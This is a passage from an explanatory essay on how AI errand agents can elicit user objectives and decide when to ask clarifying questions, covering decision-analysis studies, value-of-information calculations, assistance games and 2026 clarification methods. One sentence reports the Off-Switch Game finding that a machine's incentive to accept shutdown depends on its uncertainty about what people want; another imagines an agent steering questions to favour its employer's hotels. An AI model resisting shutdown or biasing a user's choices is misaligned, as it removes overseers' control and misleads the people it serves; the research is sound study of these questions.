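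Bond and colleagues acknowledge that none of these studies tested whether forgetting objectives leads to worse decisions. That seems likely, but someone could forget an objective and still happen to pick the option that satisfies it.

### Getting people to add to the list

In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) asked students why they had missed so many of their objectives for buying a poster. The students had listed their objectives and then seen a much longer list. Of the 78 who gave usable answers, 49 percent said they had thought too narrowly, for example by getting stuck on a few aspects, and 36 percent said they hadn't thought hard enough. The researchers also reanalyzed the earlier studies and found that people's objectives clustered in one or two categories. However, they ranked each person's categories by how many objectives the person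 had listed in them, so some clustering would have appeared by chance.

Giving people a few examples to start with did not clearly help them identify their objectives. In an experiment with 158 usable participants, MBA students who received only blank lines listed an average of 9.2 objectives for choosing a school. Those who also saw four sample objectives listed about 10.5, after an adjustment for the ones they were given, which was not reliably more. When they later saw the master list, they recognized 10.8 objectives they had missed, compared with 7.9 for the group without samples. All four samples concerned the school's reputation or quality, which may have kept people thinking about prestige. Memory researchers have similarly found that seeing part of a list makes the rest harder to recall.

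Category headings such as "personal costs" and "professional benefits" made students' lists of objectives longer and more specific, but the lists didn't cover more of what mattered to them. Students who wrote under these headings listed an average of 12.7 objectives, but they later recognized just as many that they had missed as students who had no help did.

Asking a second time and telling people that their list was incomplete worked much better. In the largest experiment, 295 MBA students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for choosing an internship and then received one of six requests to add more. Five of the requests began by telling students that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives at first, that the missing ones are just as important, and that most people can think of more without much effort.

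| Request | Objectives added, on average | Share of people who added any |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review the list and add anything missing | 0.55 | 20.0% |
| Warning, then add any others | 2.77 | 87.7% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 86.5% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94.0% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 86.7% |
| Warning, then add any others under four category headings | 3.56 | 81.4% |

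The warning alone made people add five times as many objectives. Higher targets led people to add more, but category headings did not reliably do better than the warning. An agent that ends its questions with "Anything else?" is making a request similar to the weakest one in the table.

These numbers probably overstate how much people remembered, because they are counts of lines written. In a smaller study, 20 doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic added an average of 4.5 lines at their second attempt, but only 2.9 new items from the master list. The internship students rated their additions about as important as their original objectives (7.23 against 7.28), but most of them had just read that missed objectives are as important as the others, which may have influenced their ratings.

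Bond and colleagues recommend that people first write a list without help, then try to roughly double it, and only then look at any ready-made list. Group members should do the same separately before they talk, since discussion can pull everyone toward the ideas they hear first.

### Objectives before options

Keeney calls his general approach value-focused thinking. People usually start with the available options and ask which is best. He recommends starting with what they want to achieve, then looking for options that would achieve it. A family that starts with "coast or mountains?" will compare beaches with hiking trails. If it starts with "we want the children to spend proper time with their grandparents", a rented farmhouse an hour from home might be better than either.

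The approach depends on distinguishing fundamental objectives, which the person wants for their own sake in the decision at hand, from means objectives, which matter because they help achieve something else. The same words can describe either. In an example from Bond and colleagues, some people want to increase their knowledge only because it might lead to higher pay, while others simply enjoy knowing more.

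Analysts ask "Why is this important?" to find out whether someone wants a thing for itself or as a means to something else. Suppose a user wants a hotel with a pool. If the reason is that the children need something to do while the adults rest, a lake or a good playground would also work. If the user's daughter has just learned to swim and talks about nothing else, those substitutes wouldn't work. The question is most useful when nothing available matches the literal request, because the agent can use the answer to judge which substitutes are acceptable. The analyst has to stop asking at some point, since enough repetitions will turn any objective into "to be happy", which is too general to help choose a hotel.

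The distinction also prevents double counting. Suppose a user wants to be near the station only because it shortens the journey. If an agent gives points for both closeness to the station and a short journey, it counts the journey twice. Bond and colleagues therefore advise scoring options only on fundamental objectives, and often on only a few of them. In their example, someone might list 30 objectives, use 19 to think up options, and need only 5 for the final comparison.

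### From a list to weights

The standard way to combine the objectives is the additive model, a more exact version of the weighted sum in the first section:

V = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is how an option performs on objective i, such as a price of $2,200. The function vᵢ converts this into a score from 0 to 100, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. As before, the sum is valid only if objectives don't interact, so the trade-off between any two must not depend on the rest.

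Suppose a family is choosing between the coast and the mountains. The agent scores the worst level the family would consider as 0 and the best as 100, with equal steps in between.

| | Total cost | Travel time each way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores 0 | $3,000 | 11 hours |
| Scores 100 | $1,000 | 1 hour |
| Coast | $2,200 (score 40) | 2 hours (score 90) |
| Mountains | $1,400 (score 80) | 6 hours (score 50) |

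To find the weights, analysts often use swing weighting, in which the user judges how much it is worth to move each objective from its worst level to its best:

1. The user imagines a trip that is as bad as possible on everything, with a cost of $3,000 and 11 hours of travel.
2. The agent asks which one they would improve first, if they could move only one from its worst level to its best. The user picks cost, which gets 100 points.
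3. The user compares the other improvement with that one. Cutting the journey from 11 hours to 1 seems about two-thirds as valuable, so it gets 67 points.
4. The agent divides each number by the total of 167, which gives weights of about 0.6 for cost and 0.4 for travel time.

The coast then scores 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 90 = 60, and the mountains score 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68, so the agent recommends the mountains.

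The user then remembers that food matters too. The coastal town has many good restaurants (score 90), while the mountain village has one café that closes at five (score 20). The user gives 56 points to the improvement from the worst food to the best. The total is now 223 points, so the weights become 0.45 for cost, 0.30 for travel time and 0.25 for food.

Coast: 0.45 × 40 + 0.30 × 90 + 0.25 × 90 = 67.5
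Mountains: 0.45 × 80 + 0.30 × 50 + 0.25 × 20 = 56

The coast wins easily, although the user hasn't changed their mind about anything. Cost still counts one and a half times as much as travel time. The agent doesn't need a precise weight for food. If food has a weight of f, and cost and travel time share the rest in the same proportion as before, the coast scores 60 + 30f and the mountains score 68 − 48f, so the coast is ahead whenever food counts for more than about a tenth of the decision.

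Even when the list is complete, the weights can be wrong, often because people ignore the range of outcomes. They tend to answer "How important is cost?" much the same way whether the options differ by $50 or by $5,000. Suppose the agent narrows the search to the two trips above and rescales cost, so that $2,200 now scores 0 and $1,400 scores 100. The improvement from worst to best is now $800 instead of $2,000, so cost should get 40 points instead of 100. If the agent keeps the old weights, the mountains win 65 to 49.5. With the correct weights, the coast wins about 68 to 52.

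The other well-known error is splitting bias. If an analyst divides one objective into several parts, people usually give the parts more total weight than they gave the whole. If the agent asks separately about the cost of lodging, fuel and meals, the user might give them 70, 50 and 50 points. Cost would then have 170 points, and the mountains would narrowly win again (assuming each trip scores the same on every part as it did on total cost). An agent that writes its own questions could easily cause this bias by accident, because some objectives break into parts more naturally than others.

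The agent should therefore present the weights to the user in a form they can recognize. In this example, the weights imply that the family would pay roughly $130 to shorten the journey by an hour. If that sounds absurd to the user, the agent has misunderstood something.

### Ratings, trade-offs and feeling clear

Asking people to rate how important each thing is can fail to show what they would give up, though it is simpler. *Recognizing difficult trade-offs* surveyed about 800 adult patients in family practices. Patients rated the importance of living as long as possible and of being comfortable and suffering as little as possible. Both aims received a median rating of 10 out of 10, although they often conflict near the end of life. People can honestly want both, and a doctor can't tell from the ratings which to give up. Similarly, an agent learns little from a user who rates price, comfort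 and location all as "very important".

Methods that ask people to choose between two things avoid this. In PAPRIKA, a method sold by the software company 1000minds, the user repeatedly chooses between two imaginary options that differ on only two criteria. The company's *What is the PAPRIKA method?* describes the procedure, but a vendor's page isn't evidence that the results are better.

Medical researchers have tested a related technique called values clarification. *Clarifying Values*, a systematic review, defines this as "sorting out what matters to an individual relevant to a given health decision." In *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, people considered a hypothetical choice between surgery and a form of radiotherapy. Trade-off questions did not make them feel clearer about their values or less conflicted, but the treatment they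 preferred was more likely to fit the values they had expressed. The researchers added that measure of fit after they had collected the data, so the result needs confirmation. If it holds up, user ratings may be a poor guide for designing agents, because users may not notice when a question has helped them.

Even careful methods can disagree, as one would expect from the preference reversals in the previous section. *Making Better Decisions*, by Johnson, Steffel and Goldstein, describes a study that used a decision model to recommend prostate cancer treatments for 63 men. The men rated states of health on a scale and also said how many years of life they would give up for perfect health. The two methods led to different recommendations for 21 to 52 percent of the men, depending on the assumed severity of the cancer.

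### A building code for preferences

If people partly form their preferences while answering, an interviewer has to do more than avoid disturbing those preferences. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, compare the interviewer to an architect who helps build a set of values, rather than an archaeologist who uncovers existing ones. They propose a "building code", a set of guidelines against common faults in how people construct preferences. One fault is to solve the wrong problem, with options or objectives that the person would not consider most important after some thought. The remedies for short lists and the care over ranges both help to guard against such faults.

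The comparison had appeared earlier, in work on putting a money value on environmental damage. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992) argued in *Valuing Environmental Resources* that people have strong values about things like clean air but don't hold them as dollar amounts. They cite an experiment in which people compared the seriousness of deaths from 34 causes with a standard loss to society. The standard was $1 million for one group and $10,000 for another, yet both gave almost the same multiples. One group rated a death from alcohol at 0.91 times the standard loss and the other at 0.89. The implied dollar values therefore differed by a factor of about 100.

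Gregory and colleagues expect money values to be most meaningful for things people buy regularly, such as groceries, and least meaningful for things nobody sells. A family trip includes both. The user may have a fair idea of what a hotel room is worth to them, but probably not of what the children's afternoon with their grandfather is worth. If the user says the afternoon matters more than the museum, an agent should rely on that comparison more than on a dollar figure for the afternoon.

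They also recommend breaking a complicated value into parts, since people who judge something as a whole use fewer considerations than they say they do. They would leave out considerations irrelevant to the purpose. A survey meant to predict a public vote should capture everything that will affect the vote. But if a court wants to value a damaged habitat, anger at the company responsible may be legally irrelevant, however strongly people feel it.

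Payne and colleagues similarly say that the code must depend on whether the purpose is prediction or design. An agent could face this choice when a user is still furious at an airline for losing their luggage in March. The agent should take the grudge into account when predicting which flight the user will pick, but to help them choose well, it might mention that the airline's flight is $200 cheaper and ask whether they still want to avoid it. It shouldn't quietly ignore the grudge, because no court decides which considerations are irrelevant to a family trip.

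One objection to a code like this is that it treats every influence on an answer as a fault. *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2018) argues that constructing a preference is irrational only if people do it in an unreasonable way. The usual tests of consistency assume that the context of a choice contains no relevant information, but people facing unfamiliar options may reasonably learn from it. If nearly every cottage in a valley allows dogs, a user can infer that dog owners like the place, which is useful to know whether or not dogs are on the user's list.

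An interviewer can also do too much to construct a person's preferences. After two hours with an analyst, someone may hold views they would never have formed alone. This is a serious problem for a survey meant to represent the public, most of whom never had the interview. It matters less in an errand, where the user only has to represent themselves. But the user depends on the interviewer being fair, and an agent working for a hotel chain could ask sensible questions that all favor its hotels.

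Attempts to apply the code have been small or have focused on particular fields. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes a three-stage procedure. Decision makers first practice the judgments on an unrelated problem, using values the analyst gives them. They then try the same methods on a familiar decision of their own, and finally apply them to the real one. Two managers of oyster habitats went through the procedure, and their weights appeared free of the tendency to favor the most prominent attribute, but two people are too few to show that the training was responsible. In economics, Johnston, Boyle and colleagues have recommended best practices for surveys that ask people to value public goods.

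The most promising example for an agent may be the Distribution Builder, software described by Johnson and colleagues in which people plan their retirement income by moving 100 markers on a screen. Each marker represents a 1% chance of a particular income. A meter immediately shows the total cost, so people always see how improving one part affects the rest. A trip planner could work the same way, updating the total price and arrival time as the user upgrades the hotel or adds a stop.

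Johnson and colleagues also warn that people strongly tend to keep whatever they get without making an active choice. In one experiment, 53 percent of people chose car insurance with a full right to sue when it was the default, but only 23 percent did when it wasn't. Every detail that an agent fills in on a draft plan is a default. Johnson and colleagues admit that much less is known about which ways of presenting a choice leave people more satisfied with it.

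### Whether a master list reveals wishes or suggests them

Bond and colleagues interpret the recognized objectives as things people already cared about but failed to think of. They considered whether participants had ticked extra items to look thorough, but rejected this because the answers were anonymous and people rated many of the extra items as important. The second reason is not very strong, because rating an item highly takes no more effort than ticking it, and the patients who gave 10 out of 10 to conflicting aims show how readily people give high ratings.

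Participants in the internship study also rated an objective that nobody had mentioned, mentoring other employees, and gave it an average of only 2.9 out of 9. The low rating shows that they were paying attention, but not how many would have ticked the objective if it had been on the master list. For a better test, researchers could add a few plausible but arbitrary items to half of the lists and see whether those items influenced people's choices weeks later.

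In all three of the 2008 studies, people left about half of the list blank, so they weren't agreeing to everything. But the standard for what counts as "relevant" evidently varies. MBA students ticked an average of 13.6 out of 28 objectives for choosing a school in the first of these studies, and different students ticked 18.0 out of 28 in the 2010 experiment.

For many errands, a list of options probably both reveals wants people already have and suggests new ones. A parent who sees "fenced garden" on a list of cottage features may never have thought about fences but has always wanted to keep the toddler off the road. "Hot tub" is more likely to be a pure suggestion. Asking why an item matters can help distinguish the two, because the parent will have an answer ready and the person who ticked the hot tub may not. Showing the price also helps, because a user who only thought the hot tub sounded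 nice has a reason to say no if that cottage costs $80 more.

An agent should also keep its list balanced. A list with eight items about comfort and one about cost would remind people mainly of comfort, and splitting bias would then lead them to give comfort too much weight.

### What fits into two minutes

Suppose a user writes, "Find us a long weekend away in May, two adults, two kids and my parents." The agent could start by asking what would make it a good weekend, before showing any options or examples. It should then follow up more firmly than with "Anything else?", perhaps by saying, "Most people leave out about half of what matters to them at this point. Can you think of three more things?" If one of the answers is oddly specific, such as a pool, the agent can ask why, and the whole exchange might take a minute.

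The agent can then compare the leading options by itself, using its own list of perhaps thirty things that commonly matter on family trips, and raise with the user only those on which the options differ. In the earlier example, it would have raised food, because the coast and the mountains were 70 points apart on it. The user never has to read the list, and the agent introduces fewer concerns that the user didn't already have.

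Swing weighting needs a realistic range for each objective, which the agent won't have until it has searched. It should therefore ask about the trade-off in a second short exchange, using the real options: "The mountains would save you about $800, but it's four more hours of travel each way and there's hardly anywhere to eat. Which would you prefer?" Because this asks for a choice rather than a full set of weights, the answer could overstate whatever the user considers most important. But the question uses the correct ranges, and most people can answer it in a few seconds. The agent will have to skip training sessions, repeated measurement by different methods, and weights for every objective.

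Some users may find even this too abstract. While developing a decision aid for people with a slow-growing skin cancer, researchers found that ranking statements such as "I want to avoid surgery" confused patients. *Development of a patient decision aid* reports that the team replaced the ranking with short stories about imaginary patients who chose different treatments and explained why. An agent could write two or three similar sentences about a family that picked the farmhouse and another that picked the beach, though a more appealing story could easily sway the user's choice.

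Nobody has tested this sequence as a whole. The internship students who added so many objectives were completing a course assignment. Someone booking a weekend on their phone may resent being asked for three more, and might make something up to satisfy the agent. The agent should treat objectives given under this pressure as things to look for, and shouldn't reject a good cottage over one of them without asking.

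## The theory of when to ask and when to act

An agent with two minutes of a user's attention can ask only a few questions, so it needs a way to decide which ones to ask. Decision theorists judge a question by its value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision from knowing the answer before making it. The agent should ask when that value outweighs the time and patience the question takes from the user.

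### What one question is worth

Let θ stand for what the user wants, b(θ) for the probability the agent gives to each possibility, and U(θ, a) for how good an action a would be if the user wanted θ. An agent that acts immediately takes the action with the highest expected utility:

V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

If it asks first and hears answer y, it revises its probabilities to b|y and then picks the best action. Averaging over the possible answers gives the value of the question:

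VoI = Σ p(y) V(b|y) − V(b)

The agent should ask if VoI > c, where VoI is the value of the information a question would provide and c is the burden of interrupting the person. Before subtracting c, a question's value is never negative in this theory, because the agent can ignore the answer. It is zero if no answer would change what the agent does.

In the birthday dinner example, suppose the agent must choose between a quiet restaurant and a lively one, and is 70 percent sure that the user wants quiet. A match is worth 100 points, and one kind of mistake is worse than the other.

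| | User wants quiet (70%) | User wants lively (30%) | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Book the quiet place | 100 | 40 | 82 |
| Book the lively place | 20 | 100 | 44 |

If the agent doesn't ask, it should book the quiet place, for an expected 82 points. If it asks and the user's answer is perfectly reliable, it always gets 100, so the question is worth 18 points. All of this gain comes from the 30 percent of cases in which the agent would otherwise have lost 60 points. *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* (1970) calls such a figure the expected value of perfect information and treats it as the most that any inquiry can be worth. The agent therefore shouldn't ask about noise if the question would cause the user more than 18 points of trouble, however well it is worded.

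Now suppose the user can swap a wrong booking at a loss of 10. If the agent books the quiet place and is wrong, the result is worth 90 instead of 40, so acting without asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 90 = 97. The question is then worth only 3.

Or suppose the booking is final, but the user's answer predicts what they will enjoy on the night only 80 percent of the time. The user will say "quiet" 62 percent of the time and "lively" 38 percent of the time. If the agent follows the answer, it can expect

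0.56 × 100 + 0.06 × 40 + 0.24 × 100 + 0.14 × 20 = 85.2

which makes the question worth 3.2.

| Situation | Act now | Ask first | Value of asking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final booking, reliable answer | 82 | 100 | 18 |
| Swap costs 10, reliable answer | 97 | 100 | 3 |
| Final booking, answer right 80% of the time | 82 | 85.2 | 3.2 |
| Swap costs 10, answer right 80% of the time | 97 | 98 | 1 |

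A question loses most of its value when mistakes are easy to fix or when the answer is a poor guide to what the user will enjoy. An agent should save its questions for steps the user can't undo and for matters the user can answer reliably. A guest's nut allergy is worth asking about because an allergic reaction can't be undone and the user's answer is dependable.

Unreliable answers reduce a question's value most when the agent already has a decent guess. If the answer is right with probability r, the question about noise is worth 74r − 56 points, which falls to zero when r is about 76 percent. Below that, the agent should book the quiet place whatever the user says, so it need not ask. An agent that started with no idea either way would gain 16 points from an answer that was right 80 percent of the time.

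Being able to change a booking helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. An agent that acts without asking should therefore state its assumption and the deadline for changing the booking.

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer had set out this kind of calculation for business decisions by 1961, and the decision analyst Ronald Howard developed it in *Information Value Theory* (1966). Howard objected to measuring information only by the uncertainty it removes, as Claude Shannon's theory of communication does, because that ignores the consequences. Suppose the agent has no idea whether the user prefers white or blue napkins. By Shannon's measure, the answer about napkins provides a full bit of information and the answer about noise only 0.88 bits, because the agent already leans toward quiet. But if the wrong napkins make the evening one point worse, asking about them is worth only half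 a point.

### Acting, asking or staying silent

The calculation so far assumes that the agent has to book something. Often it must also decide whether to act at all, for example by ordering a cake nobody mentioned. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) works out this case for LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's incoming email and offered to put meetings in the calendar.

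LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, using a text classifier that Horvitz's team had first trained on about 1,000 messages. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, whichever had the highest expected utility. If p is the probability that the user wants the help, then

expected utility of acting = p × (utility if wanted) + (1 − p) × (utility if unwanted)

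and the same formula applies to asking and to doing nothing. Each option gives a straight line as p rises from 0 to 1, and the points where the lines cross are the thresholds.

For the cake, suppose the right outcome is worth 100 points and the wrong one is worth nothing. Suppose also that asking always leads to the right outcome, but bothering the user subtracts 20 points. The agent should then not order the cake if it is less than 20 percent sure that the user wants one, order it if it is more than 80 percent sure, and ask in between. If the user is driving and a question subtracts 40 points, the agent should ask only between 40 and 60 percent. If a question subtracts 50 or more, the agent should never ask.

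Horvitz let these thresholds change with the situation. The threshold for acting rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action then does more harm. It falls when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help then does more harm. Users could also set the two thresholds themselves, much as someone today might tell an agent to ask before spending more than $50.

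Horvitz's team recorded how long people looked at a message before opening the calendar and found that longer messages needed more time, up to a point, so their calendar assistant, LookOut, waited before offering help. If LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user take over. An errand agent arranging a dinner could similarly send a shortlist instead of making a booking. Horvitz describes a working design but doesn't test whether it left people better off. LookOut also had an easier job than an errand agent, because it only had to judge whether the user had one particular goal, and the user could close the calendar window if it was wrong.

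### Questions that pay off only in combination

Judging questions one at a time can make an agent ask too little. Suppose an interruption costs 4 points and the user's answer about noise is right 80 percent of the time. The question is worth 3.2, so the agent shouldn't ask it. But suppose the agent could follow up with photographs of the two restaurants, and that the user's reaction is also right 80 percent of the time, with errors unrelated to those in the first answer. If the agent books the lively place only when both answers favor it, the pair is worth about 9.3 points. The agent needs the photographs only if the user first says "lively", so the expected cost is about 5.5, and asking is worthwhile after all. (Unrelated errors are a lot to hope for, since someone in a sociable mood may give the same misleading answer twice.)

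*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) treats the whole conversation as one decision problem in which the hidden part is the user's utility function. At each step, the agent can ask another question or make its final decision. Asking takes time or effort, and the answer may be wrong.

In one of Boutilier's examples, the user likes two neighboring outcomes out of six arranged in a circle, but the agent doesn't know which two. Each of six risky decisions leads to one of two neighboring outcomes with equal chances. A seventh, safe decision guarantees an outcome worth about 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Before the agent asks anything, each risky decision is worth about 0.35. Even the most helpful single answer leaves two possible pairs, and the best risky decision is then worth about 0.73, slightly less than the safe one. An agent that looks only one question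 ahead therefore asks nothing and takes the safe decision. Two or three correct answers would identify the pair and raise the result to about 0.95, and each question would subtract only 0.02. An agent running an errand makes the same mistake when it sees that no single answer would justify another choice and books the chain restaurant that everyone finds acceptable.

Boutilier calls the results preliminary. The program sometimes got stuck in loops or asked pointless questions because its estimates were too rough. It also asked users to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble on the best and worst outcomes. The examples assumed that people answer such questions wrongly at most 3 percent of the time, which looks optimistic given the preference reversals found in laboratory studies.

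### Machines that don't know the goal

Boutilier's user only answers questions, but the user in an assistance game can also help the machine learn by choosing what to do and show. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines this as a game between a human and a robot that receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ that only the human can see. Both players know the starting probability of each value of θ and see what the other does. Because the robot does well only if the human's real goal is met, it has a reason to learn and the human has a reason to teach, so nobody has to program either behavior separately.

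In their example, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that took this as ordinary behavior would infer a clear preference for paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, and the robot understands this as a hint that the two are about equally useful, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.04 to gain 3.2. Users may do something similar when they mention a restaurant they loved last year, and an agent that simply books it may mistake a hint about their tastes for a request to go back.

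In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), the same researchers applied the idea to shutting a machine down. They found that a machine's incentive to defer to a person comes from its uncertainty about what the person wants, together with the assumption that the person is good at choosing it.

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only with a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, where the number of possible goals exceeded 10⁴⁰⁰. The assistant never sees the plan for the house, so it watches the builder, predicts their next actions, and searches for moves that are likely to help. With a simulated builder, it cut the builder's actions from about 200 to 158 and raised the share of the house completed from 71 to 80 percent. Real players also needed significantly fewer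 actions and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant.

This assistant learned by acting, without asking questions. In one case it built the walls too high, the player knocked out a single block, and the assistant removed the rest of the extra row. That works because a wrong block takes one move to undo, like the easy swap in the dinner example. An agent can't learn this way by sending out twelve invitations, because they are hard to take back.

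Laidlaw and colleagues also give a reason why ordinary chatbots may ask too few questions. In the standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model learns to produce responses that people rate highly. If people rate single replies, they tend to rate a finished answer above a question, even when the question would have led to a better result.

### Three algorithms from 2026

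Language models make these ideas easier to apply because they can produce a rough probability for almost any wish without a hand-built model of the user. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have a model carry out the calculation while it talks to the user:

1. The model gives a probability to each possible goal or preference.
2. For each candidate question, it predicts how likely each answer is.
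3. It revises its probabilities as if the user had given each answer, and finds the best action in each case.
4. It subtracts the cost of asking. If the best question is still worth something, it asks. Otherwise it acts.

The researchers tested the method on guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, recommending flights and shopping from vague requests. It matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task, model and cost. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The researchers tuned the number and the threshold separately for each condition, which made the comparison demanding. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on a mixture of animal guessing, where a correct answer was worth 1 point, and diagnosis, where it was worth 10.

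| Cost per question | Best tuned alternative | Value of information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 (never asking) | −0.96 |

The last row is odd because an agent that asks only when it expects the benefit to outweigh the burden of asking should do at least as well on average as one that never asks, provided its probabilities are right. Here it did worse, so the model probably overestimated how much it would learn by asking. Picking the question with the highest estimated value could make this worse, since its estimate is often the most inflated.

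Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, train a small separate model to ask the questions. After each question and answer, they check how much more probable the user's true goal has become:

reward = (log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)) / length of the goal

The small model gets zero reward when it decides not to ask, so it learns to stay silent when a question wouldn't help. In tests with simulated customers making retail and airline requests, average success across five agents rose from 23.6 to 27.3 percent, with only 1.2 questions per task. A larger, untrained model in the same role asked 2.6 questions per task, and success fell slightly to 23.0 percent. When the researchers increased the number of questions, success rose at first, then leveled off or fell.

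Deng and colleagues also tested one of the agents with the full request given at the start. It succeeded 18 percent of the time, compared with 15.4 percent for the vague request and 17.8 percent with the trained questioner. Good questions therefore made up for nearly all of the loss from vagueness, but the agent still failed about four times out of five for other reasons. Stronger agents gained more from the questions. As agents get better at carrying out tasks, missing information should account for a larger share of their remaining failures.

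This reward is closer to Shannon's measure than to Howard's, because it doesn't measure how bad a mistake would be. The training goals partly make up for that, since they contain only details that matter to the task. For example, a question about napkins gets no reward if the goal doesn't mention them.

An agent that reports 40 percent confidence might be unsure which of many similar restaurants is best, or unsure what the user asked for, and only the user can clear up the second doubt. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) therefore has the model score two things at each step: its uncertainty about the request and its confidence in its next action. If the uncertainty about the request reaches 0.5, the agent has to ask the user.

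Half of the requests in the two main tests had details removed. Matsnev scored the agents with F1, which combines how many of the incomplete requests an agent asked about with how many of its questions were warranted. On household tasks, the average F1 across five models was 73 percent higher than with a single confidence number, and 36 percent higher than with a version that also remembered its earlier confidence. But the results varied a lot. GPT-5.1 asked about nearly half of the incomplete household requests, and its questions were almost always warranted, but it asked about only about one in ten of the incomplete shopping requests. The difference may arise because "Put a mug somewhere" obviously lacks a detail, while a shirt request that omits the color looks ordinary.

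Average success also fell from 28.6 to 27.0 percent over all tests. Matsnev attributes this to the agents reasoning too little about the task because they were checking whether the request was complete. With 2,500 runs per method, chance could explain some of the drop. The method also detects missing details but doesn't estimate whether they matter, so an agent might question a user about something as minor as napkins.

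### Probabilities, costs and missing wishes

All of these methods depend on good probabilities or a substitute for them. Suppose the agent planning the dinner is 95 percent sure about the quiet restaurant when the evidence justifies only 70 percent. It will value the question at 3 points instead of 18, and if interrupting the user loses 5 points, it will not ask. Matsnev found that GPT-5.1 was overconfident with every method and test, with average gaps of 24 to 66 percentage points between its stated confidence and its actual success. Dong and colleagues found that models were reasonably well calibrated when guessing animals but less so when guessing diseases. Planning a dinner for someone else's sister is probably more like guessing diseases, and the agent seldom learns whether it guessed right.

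Nobody has a good measure of how much of a burden an interruption is. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question and call this a first approximation. But three questions in one message are less trouble than three messages an hour apart, and the restaurant may give the table away while the agent waits for a reply. Some users enjoy planning a party and would rather be asked. The exact penalty often doesn't matter, because a question worth 18 points is worth asking whether the interruption subtracts 2 points or 12. It matters a great deal for questions worth about 3 points, and many questions are worth that little because the agent's choice is easy to reverse or the user's answer is likely to change.

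Assigning the points is also difficult. To value a question about noise, the agent needs to know how much worse a loud evening would be for a user who wanted quiet, which is part of what it is trying to learn. Boutilier's method can in principle handle this by assigning probabilities to different utility functions. A language model can also guess the points, and a rough guess will often be enough because the agent only has to decide whether the question is worth asking.

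A more serious gap concerns wishes that nobody has listed. Dong and colleagues gave their agent a fixed set of actions and questions, and Deng and colleagues needed the true goal for training. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), as in the original assistance games, both players know in advance which goals are possible and how likely each is. If an agent gives a wish zero probability, no answer can raise that probability. The agent would therefore assign no value to asking people to think of three more things they care about unless those things were already on its list, yet such requests worked well in the experiments by Bond and colleagues. An agent could reserve some probability for "something I haven't thought of" and estimate its value from how often people leave out things that matter, but none of these algorithms does so.

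De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, argue that value of information doesn't directly cover conversations that have no specified decision or list of targets, such as a journalist's interview. An errand does end in a decision, but its early questions can be just as open. De Lima and Yang asked 11 language models whether statements were worth pursuing for various purposes and found only modest agreement, with most correlations between 0.2 and 0.6. In simulated interviews of 100 steps, the number of topics covered ranged from 23 to 45, depending only on which model chose what to pursue. The interviews were about opinions on controversial subjects rather than errands, but an agent that relies on a model's sense of what is worth asking may still explore quite different wishes after a change of model.

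The theory also assumes that the user's utility stays the same, as it does in Boutilier's model and in that of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who describe the reward parameters as static. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets preferences change from one round to the next, but only in a sequence fixed before the game begins, and proves basic limits on what an assistant can learn without that restriction. It therefore leaves out preferences that change because of what the agent asks or shows.

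*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated people who were still finding out which of several options they liked, with an assistant that learned from their choices. The assistant usually improved their results, but it could leave them worse off than having no assistant if it assumed they already knew their own tastes and only occasionally slipped. Similarly, a user planning their first big party may be experimenting with their early choices.

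Treating an answer as right 80 percent of the time allows for some instability, but it still assumes there is a fact for the answer to be right about. That assumption makes sense for a restaurant's noise level, because the user will either enjoy the quiet restaurant or wish they were somewhere livelier. But if the user has no view yet on whether there should be speeches, it isn't clear what an accurate answer would be, and the formula can't supply one.

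## Theory for wishes that are unsettled, changing or hard to compare

An agent that aims to satisfy preferences faces a difficulty when a user has no view on speeches, when a wish does not last, or when the user knows both options well and still cannot rank them. In each case, the agent has no settled preference to satisfy, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what it should do instead.

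### Wishes that come from the menu

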